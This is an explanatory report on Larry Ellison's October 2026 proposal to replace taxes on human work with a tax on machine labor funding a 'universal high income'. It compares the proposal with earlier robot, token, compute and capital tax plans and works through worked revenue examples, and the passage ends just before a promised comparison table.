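# Larry Ellison's October 2026 proposal to tax machine labor and fund a universal income

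## What Ellison proposed

Larry Ellison is the co-founder, chair and chief technology officer of Oracle, an American company that sells business software and rents out computing power. In late October 2026, at Oracle's annual conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that governments stop taxing people's work and instead tax the value of the work that robots and artificial intelligence do. Governments would use the money to pay everyone a high income.

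Such a tax is called a machine-labor tax. The more familiar term, "robot tax", covers any tax aimed at automation, including the removal of a tax break. A universal basic income is an equal, regular cash payment to everyone, whatever they earn. A negative income tax pays only people whose income is below a set level, and the payment shrinks as they earn more. Ellison used the phrase "universal high income", which means a payment large enough to give everyone a comfortable living, not just a minimum. The term has no fixed amount in law or economics.

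Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was using the phrase "universal high income" before Ellison took it up. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk called universal high income, paid through federal checks, the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), Musk expects work to become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, and sees no need for anyone to save money because he expects poverty to be gone. In these statements, Musk says the US federal government would pay the income but doesn't say where the money would come from. Ellison proposed funding it with a tax on machine labor.

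### Why the tax on work matters

The US government gets most of its revenue by taxing what people earn. Individual income taxes brought in $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of all federal revenue (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*). Some of that came from taxing interest, dividends and small-business profits rather than work. Payroll taxes supply roughly another third of federal revenue. Employers and workers owe them only on wages, and they fund Social Security and much of Medicare. Taxes on company profits bring in much less.

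A hypothetical example shows how automation could reduce this revenue. Suppose an unmarried worker earns $60,000 a year. Under the US rules for 2026, the worker and the employer each owe payroll tax of 7.65% of the wage, or $9,180 in total, and the worker owes about $5,000 in federal income tax. The Treasury receives about $14,200 from the job.

If the employer replaces the worker with a machine service that costs $40,000 a year, its profit rises by $24,590, because the job used to cost it $64,590, including its half of the payroll tax. At the corporate tax rate of 21%, the employer owes about $5,200 more. If a quarter of the $40,000 is profit for the company that supplies the machine, that company owes another $2,100. Together they owe about $7,300 more, roughly half the tax the job used to yield.

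The example omits the taxes that the supplier's staff pay on their wages and that shareholders pay on dividends. Competition, however, may force the employer to pass its savings on to customers, which would eliminate the extra profit and the tax on it. The largest omission is what happens to the worker. If the worker soon finds another job at the same pay, they keep paying the same taxes, and the Treasury comes out ahead. Automation drains public revenue only if it permanently pushes large numbers of people out of well-paid work.

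In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, the computer scientist Etzioni (2026) agrees with Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, that young people are the first to lose work to AI. He also agrees that AI is shrinking the tax base (whatever a government taxes) that funds public benefits. But he argues that two of Gates's three proposed fixes would fail. Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, had reached a position close to Ellison's by March 2026. Angelo reports that Yang wants the country to stop taxing labor and raise the money from AI instead.

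### The keynote

Ellison spoke on Tuesday, October 27 (Bruce, 2026, *Larry Ellison's AI pitch to Epic hospitals*). After some opening remarks, he sat down with Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health and life sciences division and once headed the federal agency in charge of Medicare and Medicaid. Taxation was a side matter, and much of the conversation was a sales pitch. Oracle has been a large supplier of hospital software since it bought the medical-records company Cerner in 2022. Ellison explained how a hospital that runs a competitor's records system could switch on Oracle's cancer module without moving any data (Smith, 2026, *Larry Ellison Says Oracle Health Modules Plug Into Epic*).

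The fullest account of Ellison's tax remarks is a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, *החזון של אורקל* ("Oracle's vision") (Or-El, 2026). Or-El reports that, after discussing medicine, Ellison described a world in which robots do more and more of the work that people do now. He argued that governments should tax the economic value that robots produce in place of human labor, and could then finance a high income for the whole population. Or-El prints the scheme's name, Universal High Income, in English in the Hebrew text, so the phrase is very probably Ellison's own. Ellison also expected prices to fall, giving the example of a house built entirely by robots, and expected all of this to happen within his listeners' lifetimes.

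Or-El's earlier report, *רוב סוגי הסרטן ייעלמו בתוך 10 שנים*, takes its title from the more widely noticed forecast that most cancers will disappear within ten years. It reports the same central claim, that machines will create the wealth and governments will have to change how they tax to share it out. English-language coverage is broadly consistent. Hale (2026), in *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich*, quotes Ellison's view that AI will make the world "healthier and wealthier" and adds that governments will need to change. Nagraj (2026), in *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier*, omits the word "high" from the headline, but Ellison promised a universal high income, which would cost far more than an ordinary basic income.

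A Spanish version, Montoro's (2026) *Podemos tener un ingreso universal por producto*, adds to the confusion by attributing to Ellison a phrase that translates roughly as "we can have a universal income per product". Read literally, the phrase suggests a tax on each item that machines make rather than on the value of their work. Nothing in Or-El's account supports that reading, and a translation error seems the likelier explanation.

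Ellison also said the shift would take more than a decade, which is close to Musk's timetable. He cited Milton Friedman, the American economist who argued for a negative income tax in the 1960s. That reference is harder to reconcile with the rest of his proposal, because Friedman's scheme pays people with low incomes and Ellison promised everyone a high income. A government could design a payment that does some of both, but Ellison did not describe one.

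### What the proposal leaves open

As Or-El reports it, the proposal can be stated in two or three sentences, so a legislature that wanted to enact it would have to work out nearly all the details.

A tax on machines' work has to define what counts as a machine's work. Or-El refers to robots throughout, and an inspector can at least count robots, but much of the work that AI takes over happens in software. Ellison's own examples include both. According to Montoro, he mentioned robot surgeons and aircraft autopilots to show how technology can take over certain tasks. An autopilot flies most of a long flight while two pilots sit in the cockpit on full pay. The tax would have to specify whether the autopilot has done the pilots' work or the pilots have done it with a better tool, because in the second case there may be nothing to tax.

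"Economic value" is no clearer. It could mean the wage a human would have earned for the task, the price the customer pays, or the profit left after the machine's costs. These amounts can differ widely for a single operation by a surgical robot. Ellison also did not say who would owe the tax. It could be the hospital that uses the robot, the manufacturer, or a leasing company that owns it.

Ellison gave no rate for the tax, and the rate needed depends on whether it replaces taxes on work, as he proposed, or is added to them. If it replaces them, it must make up the revenue that governments give up before it can fund any universal income. In the United States, that could be most of the $2.6 trillion from the income tax, plus payroll taxes. If governments keep taxing wages, all the revenue from the machine-labor tax can go to payments, but this would break the promise to stop taxing human work.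 Governments could also lower taxes on work gradually as the new tax rises. They would need a rule for how fast to do this, and in the early years, when machines do little of the work, the new tax would raise too little to replace much of the old revenue.

The size of the payment is also undefined. "High" might mean the average wage, twice the poverty line, or enough to live comfortably once robots have made houses and surgery cheap. The last reading is probably closest to Ellison's thinking, given his emphasis on falling costs, and it would let a modest check count as a high income. It also makes the promise hard to test, because the amount depends on future prices. "Everyone" also needs a definition that settles whether children, recent immigrants and citizens living abroad would qualify.

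Ellison spoke of governments in general, whereas Musk's version has the federal government sending the checks. In the United States, Congress would have to pass any federal tax, but most states levy their own income taxes and would face the same loss of revenue. The problem is harder across borders, because a data center in one country can do the work of clerks in another. The clerks' country loses the wages and the taxes on them, while the machines are in the other country. Ellison stressed that new cancer treatments should reach the whole world and not only rich people in New York or California, but Or-El does not report a similar assurance about the income.

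### A change from 2025

A year earlier, at the same conference, Ellison had said that AI would enhance people rather than replace them. But a universal income funded by a tax on machine labor makes sense mainly if machines take over a great deal of paid work.

Still, part of the later argument was already in the 2025 speech. The National (2025) quotes Ellison calling AI systems "remarkable electronic brains" that would solve humanity's hardest problems, and predicting that robots would be "much better surgeons than human beings". In the transcript, *Oracle at AI World 2025*, he adds that robots would perform much surgery more precisely and accurately than people can. It is hard to describe such robots as enhancing surgeons if they are much better at surgery. In 2026 Ellison used surgery as an example again, describing a robot that might cut out only the cancerous cells and spare the healthy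 tissue around them, and that would in time do the job almost perfectly and for less money. His technical forecast had barely changed, but he added the economic consequence that somebody will no longer earn a wage for that work.

### Oracle's stake

Ellison has a financial interest in the AI growth he forecasts. Oracle builds the data centers in which other companies train and run AI, and it sells AI tools to its own software customers. In the 2025 keynote he called AI training a big opportunity and said Oracle was a major participant in building for it.

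The bet has been expensive. In March 2026, Fortune reported that Oracle had grown 22% but had a cash flow of minus $24.7 billion. By August, Amaro (2026), in *A aposta bilionária de Larry Ellison*, was describing soaring debt and a 60% fall in the share price, and asking whether Ellison, whose fortune had once reached $400 billion, was heading for a historic tumble. When Ellison promised in 2026 that machines would make everyone richer, Oracle was cutting jobs and needed customers to buy a great deal of machine work soon.

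The tax would fall directly on Oracle's line of business, though a cynic could say with some justification that the promise of a universal income makes automation easier to accept, and that a tax more than a decade away costs Oracle nothing today. At the conference Cormac Watters, who runs Oracle's applications business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told Or-El that about 80% of the customers for Fusion, its main suite of business software, now use AI tools, up from about 25% a year before. One new product lets AI agents carry out business processes under the same limits as the employee they act for, so an agent working for someone who may approve payments of up to $100,000 has to stop and ask a human about anything larger. This is a plain case of a machine doing office work, and a machine-labor tax that left it out would miss much of what AI does in offices. How much of the tax fell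 on Oracle's shareholders and how much on its customers would depend on how much Oracle could add to its prices.

Ellison also has more access to government than most people who propose tax changes. Fortune reported in March that President Trump had picked him for a technology advisory council, along with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Altman's warning and other responses

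Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI and a guest at the conference, warned that the path to the future Ellison described is full of dangers, according to Or-El's summary. Altman has also moved away from the kind of payment Ellison has in mind. Knight reports that in May 2026 Altman said fixed cash payments alone would not be enough to handle the economic changes AI brings, and that he favored giving citizens an ownership stake in AI-driven wealth, for example through public funds. Rajan quotes him preferring "universal basic wealth" to universal basic income. An ownership share grows with the machines' earnings, while a government payment depends on each new legislature keeping both the payment and the tax in place.

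Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is closer to Ellison's position on the payment than on the tax. Knight quotes an essay in which Amodei writes that long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor on a large scale, and that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could finance it. Governments already know how to tax profits and capital gains, whereas Ellison's tax would require them to work out which part of a company's output came from a machine.

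Ellison's remarks drew more news coverage than debate. Or-El calls the vision utopian and points out to doubters that driverless cars and ChatGPT would also once have sounded like science fiction. That is a fair point about the technology, but the tax could fail even if every robot worked as promised.

The most direct objection to the tax was published months before the keynote. In *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Muresiano (2026) argues that special taxes on computing power or on tokens, the small units of text and data that AI models process, would damage a tax code that has proved resilient through history and does not need "an apocalypse clause". Ellison would tax the value of the work, not the computing behind it, so the criticism does not apply exactly. But his plan would also create a new tax for a single technology, and it goes further than the taxes Muresiano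 attacks because he wants the new tax to replace the old ones.

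## Choosing what to tax: earlier robot-tax proposals

A legislature that took up Ellison's idea would first have to choose a tax base, and it could draw on many earlier proposals. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper for a policy group at Vanderbilt University, lists options ranging from a fee on the water that data centers use to higher taxes on inherited wealth. Most plans called robot taxes base the tax on one of five things: the worker who loses a job, the machine or task that replaces the worker, the tax break a company gets for buying the machine, the use of an AI model, or the money that AI companies and their owners make. The choice determines which company pays and whether revenue rises or falls as machines get cheaper.

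### The displaced worker

The best-known robot-tax proposal comes from a February 2017 interview with Bill Gates. He told the news site Quartz that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and Social Security tax on it. If a robot takes over, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *QOTD by Bill Gates on the need to tax robots*). *Reforming the Fiscal Architecture for an Automated World* (2026) includes a longer quotation, in which Gates adds that the tax should be at the same level as the worker's.

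Gates did not draft a bill, and he left open who would pay. He thought some of the money could come from the profits companies make by saving on labor, and some from a direct tax on robots. He wanted governments to spend it on work that people do better than machines, such as caring for the elderly and teaching smaller classes. He was also content for the tax to slow automation a little. No government adopted the idea. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, asked at the time why anyone would single out robots when airport check-in kiosks, word processors and mobile banking had also eliminated jobs.

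Gates returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay. Pringle's *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026) quotes his complaint that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". He now wanted to tax AI tokens as well as robots. A few weeks later he told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that a robot that replaces a worker should pay FICA (US payroll) taxes, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026). Taken literally, that is a smaller tax than the one Gates described in 2017, which also covered the worker's income tax.

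Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York and a Democratic presidential candidate, offered a more detailed plan in September 2019. A large company that eliminated jobs through automation would have to find its workers comparable new jobs or pay five years of payroll taxes up front for each person it let go. De Blasio wanted a new federal agency to oversee automation and issue permits for it, and he planned to spend the revenue on jobs in fields such as health care and green energy. He quit the race later that month, and the plan went no further.

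Senator Bernie Sanders revived the idea in October 2025, in a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. With the help of ChatGPT, the staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They proposed a robot tax on large corporations that replace workers, with the proceeds going to the workers harmed, and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Sanders has since moved on to a much larger demand, for public ownership of half of the leading AI companies.

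A tax on displacement appeals to voters. Ramzanali cites a June 2026 poll by Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group, in which 69% of working-class voters favored taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to support workers. The tax also has a precedent, since American states already charge most employers a higher unemployment-insurance tax after they lay people off.

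But this tax base misses much of the work that robots do. Suppose a warehouse company replaces 200 packers with robots, and a new competitor opens a warehouse that has used robots from the start. The first company owes tax on 200 people, while the competitor owes nothing because it has displaced nobody on its own payroll. Yet the competitor's robots do the same work and may take the first company's customers. Companies could also avoid the tax by shrinking slowly, without replacing people who retire.

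Even an ordinary layoff would be hard to classify. Fortune reports that Sam Altman has complained of "AI washing", in which some companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Under a displacement tax, an executive who now impresses investors by crediting AI with job cuts would have a strong incentive to tell the tax office that weak sales caused them.

### The machine or the task

Taxing the machine itself would cover the new warehouse, because its robots would count whether or not they had replaced anyone. The European Parliament considered a version of this in 2016 and 2017. In a draft resolution on robots and the law, Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their financial results, so that governments could charge tax and social security contributions on that share. In the same passage,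 a decade before Ellison's proposal, she also asked member states to seriously consider a general basic income.

The version of the tax that reached the full parliament would have charged robots' owners to fund support or retraining for workers who lost their jobs. On February 16, 2017, the parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, but without the tax. Delvaux blamed the center-right and liberal groups for refusing to consider the possible damage to the job market, while the robot industry's trade body welcomed the outcome. Approving the tax proposal would not have created a tax, because the resolution was a request to the European Commission and European Union tax laws normally need the consent of every member government.

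Ahn (2024), in *Navigating the future of work*, proposed a narrower base. Companies would pay a tax when they deploy robots or AI systems that can make decisions on their own. The revenue would support displaced workers, and the tax would discourage automation that brings only marginal benefits. Ahn, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, suggests that governments might have to give robots legal personhood so that the tax has a defined subject in law. That would be a large legal change to make for a tax. A company could also try to avoid the tax by having a person approve the system's decisions and claiming that the system makes none on its own.

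Zak Kidd, founder of the AI company AskHumans, would tax the tasks robots do, which avoids having to define a robot. In March 2026 he told Fortune that businesses should pay a fee for each specific activity in which a humanoid robot replaces a human worker. The money would go to the state government to replace the taxes lost when the worker is replaced. Kidd was pitching the idea to governors at the time, and his example was a hotel that replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a $2-an-hour robot.

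He gave no rate for the levy, but at his hotel it could replace all the lost payroll tax and still leave the robot at about a fifth of the housekeeper's cost, assuming the two clean at the same speed. Payroll taxes on the housekeeper's $28 hourly wage, counting both the employer's and the worker's half, come to about $4.28. If the state charged the hotel that much for each hour of robot housekeeping, the robot would cost $6.28 an hour. The housekeeper costs the hotel a little over $30 an hour, including its half of the payroll tax.

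Kidd leaves AI software out of his proposed tax. He argues that once a company works AI into its office routines, it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from the human's. He also sees AI as helping office workers, and humanoid robots as replacing manual workers. Making a hotel bed is a distinct task, so an inspector could at least count the beds a robot made. Limiting the tax to humanoid robots is harder to defend, because a hotel could avoid it by buying a cleaning machine on wheels, and manufacturers would mostly respond by building robots without legs.

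In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI*, a skeptic warns that a government is in trouble if it can't identify its tax base. "What counts as one robot?" he asks. A factory arm with three tools might be one robot or three, and under a flat fee per robot, its owner would count it as one to pay less tax.

### A smaller tax break

A 2017 tax change in South Korea is often called the world's first robot tax. That August, the government announced that it would reduce a tax credit for companies that invest in equipment to raise their productivity. Before the change, companies could subtract between 3% and 7% of such an investment from their tax bills, with higher rates for smaller companies. In 2018, the government lowered the credit by up to two percentage points, so a company that bought equipment for 100 million won could owe up to 2 million won more. The extra revenue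 went into the general budget rather than a fund for displaced workers.

The Korean press called this a robot tax, and the name caught on abroad, but South Korea did not tax companies for owning or using robots. The credit also covered many kinds of productivity equipment, and the size of the cut did not depend on whether anyone lost a job. Perhaps the best reason to reject the label is that the government extended the credit, which was due to expire at the end of 2017, and so continued to subsidize automation, though less generously.

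Calling a cut to a tax credit a robot tax makes some economic sense. A company deciding whether to buy a robot compares the robot's after-tax cost with what it will save. Cutting the credit raises that cost as much as a new tax of the same size, so the company has little reason to care which one it faces. Cutting the credit also has a practical advantage, because the tax office already knows who claims it. But a government can raise the cost of robots this way only until the credit is gone.

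Some American proposals work the same way. In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed limiting federal tax benefits for new data centers. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that these benefits include 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment from its taxable profit in the year of purchase. Sanders's 2025 report also targeted full immediate deductions for equipment.

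Spreading out the deduction for a machine adds little to its cost. At the 21% corporate rate, a company that buys a $1 million machine saves $210,000 in tax this year if it can deduct the full price immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same $210,000 in five installments of $42,000. At an interest rate of 7%, the delay would cost it about $26,000, or 2.6% of the machine's price. That is close to South Korea's two points, and is unlikely to stop a hotel from buying Kidd's $2-an-hour robot.

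Leddy found that experts from different political camps kept returning to neutrality, the principle that taxes should not favor one way of doing business over another. People who agree on the principle can still disagree about what it requires. Ramzanali, citing work by the economists Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, writes that current law taxes capital more lightly than labor, so ending the tax breaks for capital would restore a balance. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, replies that the tax code does not favor capital, and he also rejects the common claim that workers are losing ground to it. If Michel is right, cutting the breaks would bias the tax system against machines.

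### The use of AI

None of these tax bases covers much software. An insurance company that uses an AI model to handle claims buys no robot, and it may rent computing power rather than own equipment that qualifies for a credit. But it does pay for the tokens the model processes. AI companies already count tokens to bill their business customers, so a token tax could use those counts.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, define a token tax as a surcharge on model use that the seller adds at the point of sale. They present it as a successor to the older robot taxes. Its supporters in business include the investor Mark Cuban. Gates now wants a token tax alongside his robot tax, and the Texas congressman Greg Casar has put one into a bill (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe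 target for taxes* (2026) listed token taxes among several plans that progressives were floating before the midterm elections. Congress has not enacted a token tax.

*Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, which Weinberg wrote on behalf of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests a 10% surcharge on token charges. DuckDuckGo sells access to AI models and would have to pay the tax itself. The leading AI companies would collect it, and the money would go into a protected fund that Congress could spend only on displaced workers. Weinberg chose 10% to match roughly what employers pay in payroll taxes. The employer share of Social Security and Medicare taxes is 7.65%, so 10% is somewhat high unless it includes unemployment insurance.

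Comparing the two rates is misleading because an employer's payroll tax is a percentage of a wage, while the surcharge is a percentage of a much smaller AI bill. If a company replaces a $60,000 clerk with $2,000 worth of tokens, a 10% surcharge raises $200, while the employer's half of the payroll tax alone would have raised $4,590. As AI gets cheaper, companies have more reason to replace people with it, and a percentage surcharge collects less from each replacement.

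A fixed charge per million tokens would not shrink in this way, but it would fall most heavily on the cheapest models. A company could also reduce its bill by choosing a model that does the same work in fewer tokens. AI companies could redefine the unit, and two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The skeptic quoted by Bloomberg Government asks how anyone would "identify one token" in a digital world where companies can multiply and divide such things at will. A company that runs its own model on its own computers may also never sell a token.

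According to Michel, Andrew Yang prefers to tax computing power. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has called a compute tax a sensible tool to consider for slowing automation. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that the tax would hold back innovation and the resulting productivity gains. Computing power is easier to define than a robot, but it has even less to do with jobs. An hour on the same chip can replace a translator or help a laboratory look for a drug that nobody was working on.

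Economists raise a more general difficulty with any tax on use. Korinek (2026), writing with Lee Lockwood, argues that governments should distinguish final services from productive investment. A person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is buying a final service, while a bakery that schedules deliveries with the same chatbot is using it to produce something else. If the government taxes the bakery's use, some of the tax ends up in the price of bread, and if the supermarket that sells the bread also uses AI, the price includes tax on that use too. A sales tax charged once on the finished loaf raises money without changing how bakers make it.

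The machines Ellison talks about, which build houses and perform surgery, are nearly all used in production. A government that followed the usual advice to leave production untaxed would therefore exempt most of the work he wants to tax.

### AI companies, profits and capital

The remaining proposals tax the people and companies who get rich from machines, regardless of what the machines do. Ellison's proposal is closest to that of Yang, who argues for shifting taxes from labor to AI because a tax discourages whatever it falls on, and a government should not discourage hiring when jobs are under threat. In his 2020 presidential campaign, Yang backed a quite different tax for essentially the same cause. He promised every American adult $1,000 a month, funded largely by a value-added tax, which is a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production. Neither of Yang's tax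 proposals has become law.

Dario Amodei has also suggested more than one tax. In May 2025 he suggested that AI companies might pay perhaps 3% of the revenue they earn each time somebody uses a model. He called this a token tax, although the base was revenue. By July 2026 he had broadened this to the taxes mentioned earlier, on "relevant companies" or capital gains. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he also wanted tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. Amodei did not define "relevant", which could mean the handful of companies that train large models or every business that uses one. The second group would soon include most of the economy.

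A tax on AI companies' profits would currently raise very little. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make a profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. The profits go to companies that sell the infrastructure or distribute the products, and five of these (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A tax on revenue or tokens would also raise money from unprofitable companies, but it would add to their losses.

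Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, proposes taxing capital gains at the same rates as wages and using the proceeds to exempt everyone who earns less than $100,000 from federal income tax (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*). He expects AI to shift income heavily from labor to capital. His plan would tax both at the same rates, so the law would not need to mention AI and officials would not have to identify robots.

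The plan may not raise enough money. According to Fortune, people who earn $100,000 or less paid about 15% of federal income tax last year. That is roughly $390 billion of the $2.6 trillion total. The top rate is 20% on long-term capital gains and 37% on wages. For the 17-point difference to raise $390 billion, Americans would need to declare about $2.3 trillion of gains a year, all of it taxed at the top rate. They declared about $2 trillion in 2021, an exceptional year, and many investors would respond to a higher rate by holding on to their shares. Khosla said the plan would work without raising the overall tax burden, which might be true if AI makes capital gains much larger.

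Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed taxing companies on their market value rather than their income. Each year, every large company would give shares worth 2.5% of its market value to an American Equity Fund. Owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly payment in money and shares, which Altman thought could reach about $13,500 within a decade. A company can issue shares even if it makes no profit, and taxing its whole value avoids having to work out which part machines produced. Existing shareholders would pay through dilution. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years.

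No legislature took up the plan, but its central idea has spread. In April 2026, an OpenAI policy paper called for a national wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens, with AI companies supplying some of the initial money. Lichtenberg notes that the paper gave no corporate tax rate and quotes a critic, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

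Sanders wants to go much further than Altman did. He has called for a one-time tax that would transfer half of the shares in the leading AI companies to a public fund modeled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money. Peter Coy of the New York Times, in a column excerpted by TaxProf Blog, traces the plan to an article by two law professors. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision to defend the legality of collecting a tax in shares. The decision allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells and use them to reseed the beds of the Chesapeake Bay. Winning political support for the tax may be harder than defending it in court. In *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*, Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC told Leddy that congressional Republicans had been largely quiet about any new AI tax. President Trump has said that AI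 companies should give something back to the public, which could mean almost any policy.

### Other ways to sort the proposals

Ramzanali sorts the 34 taxes mainly by who pays, and the resulting groups only partly match the five bases used here. Layoff taxes, surcharges for displaced workers and the classic robot tax are "automation taxes" because employers pay them, while a tax on a robot's gross receipts is grouped with taxes on AI companies and products. Two taxes on the same robot can therefore belong to different groups if the business that uses the robot owes one and the business that sells its services owes the other. Ellison's proposal can't be placed in Ramzanali's scheme until someone decides who would owe the tax.

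The list also includes taxes on data centers, chips and data, three groups that robot-tax debates tend to ignore. Their main attraction is that the things they tax are physical or already recorded. A power company, for example, knows how much electricity a data center uses. But an electricity tax falls equally on a data center that stores family photographs and one that runs AI agents in place of clerks. It makes more sense as a response to the pressure on local communities, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts among the costs that AI developers shift onto others.

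The purpose of a tax may be a better guide than its base. ITEP, a left-leaning tax institute in Washington, groups the options by whether Congress wants to share the gains more fairly, deal with specific harms, or acquire a public stake in AI companies. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers have been asking "which tax?" before deciding what they want it to achieve. Elena Patel later surveyed the proposals with Aparna Mathur in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), published in the same month as Ellison's speech.

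The complaint is fair, because some of the purposes conflict. De Blasio wanted his tax to protect jobs. If it had succeeded completely, companies would have stopped eliminating jobs and the tax would have raised nothing. Ellison's tax, by contrast, must raise enormous sums every year, so it depends on machines doing as much work as possible.

The price of AI matters just as much. In the earlier example, a company replaces a $60,000 worker with a machine service that costs $40,000 a year. Suppose the service's price later drops to $4,000. The table is based on the assumption that the whole price consists of token charges paid to an AI company.

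| Proposal | Tax if the service costs $40,000 | Tax if it costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates in 2017: the worker's income and payroll taxes | $14,200 a year | $14,200 a year |
| Gates in 2026: payroll taxes only | $9,180 a year | $9,180 a year |
| De Blasio: five years of payroll taxes | $45,900 once | $45,900 once |
| Weinberg: 10% surcharge on token charges | $4,000 a year | $400 a year |
| Amodei in 2025: 3% of AI revenue | $1,200 a year | $120 a year |

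Taxes based on the lost wage keep their value, but by the time the service costs $4,000, a tax of $14,200 is more than three times its price. Taxes based on the price of AI never become that large relative to the price, but they shrink toward zero as the technology improves.

### Where Ellison's proposal fits

Ellison proposed to tax the economic value that robots produce. That wording rules out several earlier tax bases. A flat fee per robot or a fixed charge per token does not vary with that value. Cutting a tax break affects the purchase of a machine but not the work it does afterward. Altman's share tax falls on what a company is worth, which includes its brand, patents and investors' expectations. De Blasio's tax is paid only once, while a robot may work for twenty years.

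Each of the three possible meanings of "economic value" noted earlier has a predecessor. Gates's tax base in 2017 was the replaced wage, meaning what people would have earned for the job. A tax on the price customers pay would resemble Ramzanali's robot gross receipts tax or Weinberg's surcharge. The profit from machines is close to what Delvaux wanted companies to report in Europe. Kidd's task levy could be used to collect a tax on any of the three, if the fee for each task reflected its value.

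An example from the keynote shows how much these readings differ. Or-El quotes Ellison as saying that if labor makes up 80% of the cost of a house and robots do all the building, the cost could fall by 80%. The seller would still make a profit, he added, but the price would no longer be several times the cost of the materials. By that reasoning, a house that now costs $500,000 to build, $400,000 for labor and $100,000 for materials, would cost about $100,000 if robots built it.

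If the robots' value is the wage they replace, they have produced $400,000 worth of work on that house. A tax at the combined payroll rate of 15.3% would be $61,200, adding more than half to the cost of building it. If their value is what the builder pays for their work, it is close to zero, because Ellison's own example assumes that robot labor costs next to nothing. The tax would then raise almost no money from a house built entirely by machines. Measuring their value by profit gives a figure somewhere in between, depending on how far competition forces builders to lower their prices.

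So Ellison's two promises conflict. Robot labor must cost very little to make houses cheap, but it must also yield a lot of tax revenue to fund a universal high income. Only a tax based on the replaced wage would reliably raise that much, and it would take back some of the savings he promised home buyers.

Very little in Ellison's proposal is new. Gates wanted to tax robots like workers nine years earlier, and the European draft had already linked such a tax to a basic income. Yang called for an end to taxes on labor in March 2026. The closest precedent is OpenAI's April 2026 paper, which proposed moving the tax base away from wages, suggested levies on automated labor and promised citizens a direct share of the returns. But OpenAI expected corporate income and capital gains to become the main sources of revenue, with the levy on automated labor as an addition.

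Ellison gave the machine-labor tax the main role. It would replace the taxes on human work, which bring in about three-quarters of federal revenue by the estimate Ramzanali cites, and pay for an income well above the minimum. He would also use the money differently from most of his predecessors. Gates and de Blasio wanted to create jobs for people displaced by machines, and Sanders wanted to help workers who had been harmed, whereas Ellison would pay everybody, including people who have never had a job.

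## Measuring a machine's work and collecting the tax

Employers withhold tax from each paycheck and report the amount, and workers report it too, so the tax office can compare the two figures. A machine receives no wage, and what its owner pays for the purchase, electricity and repairs doesn't show what its work was worth. Faivre and Cen consider a payroll tax the most natural way to replace payroll taxes lost to automation, but they concede that the "pay" of an AI "worker" may be hard to measure. A government that wants to tax machine labor therefore needs a rule for valuing it.

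### Four ways to value the work

Three of the measures match the possible meanings of "economic value" described earlier. For Zak Kidd's hotel robot, the replaced wage is the $28 an hour a housekeeper would have earned.

The hotel pays $2 an hour for the service. A tax on that price would work like a sales tax on machine work, with the rental company's invoice as the evidence.

A narrower measure starts with that price and subtracts running costs, including a share of what the robot cost to buy. If those costs come to $1.50 an hour, only the rental company's 50-cent margin is taxable. Taxing that margin is close to an ordinary profit tax that applies only to machines.

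Under the last measure, the government charges a fixed amount for each hour a robot runs or each million tokens an AI model processes. A meter counts the hours or tokens, so no one has to estimate what the work is worth.

### Ellison's house

The table applies all four measures to the house from Ellison's keynote, which takes $400,000 of human labor and $100,000 of materials to build. If robots did all the building for $40,000, the cost before tax would fall from $500,000 to $140,000. The tax rate is 25% for the first three measures. The fixed charge is assumed to be $5 an hour for 2,000 hours of robot work.

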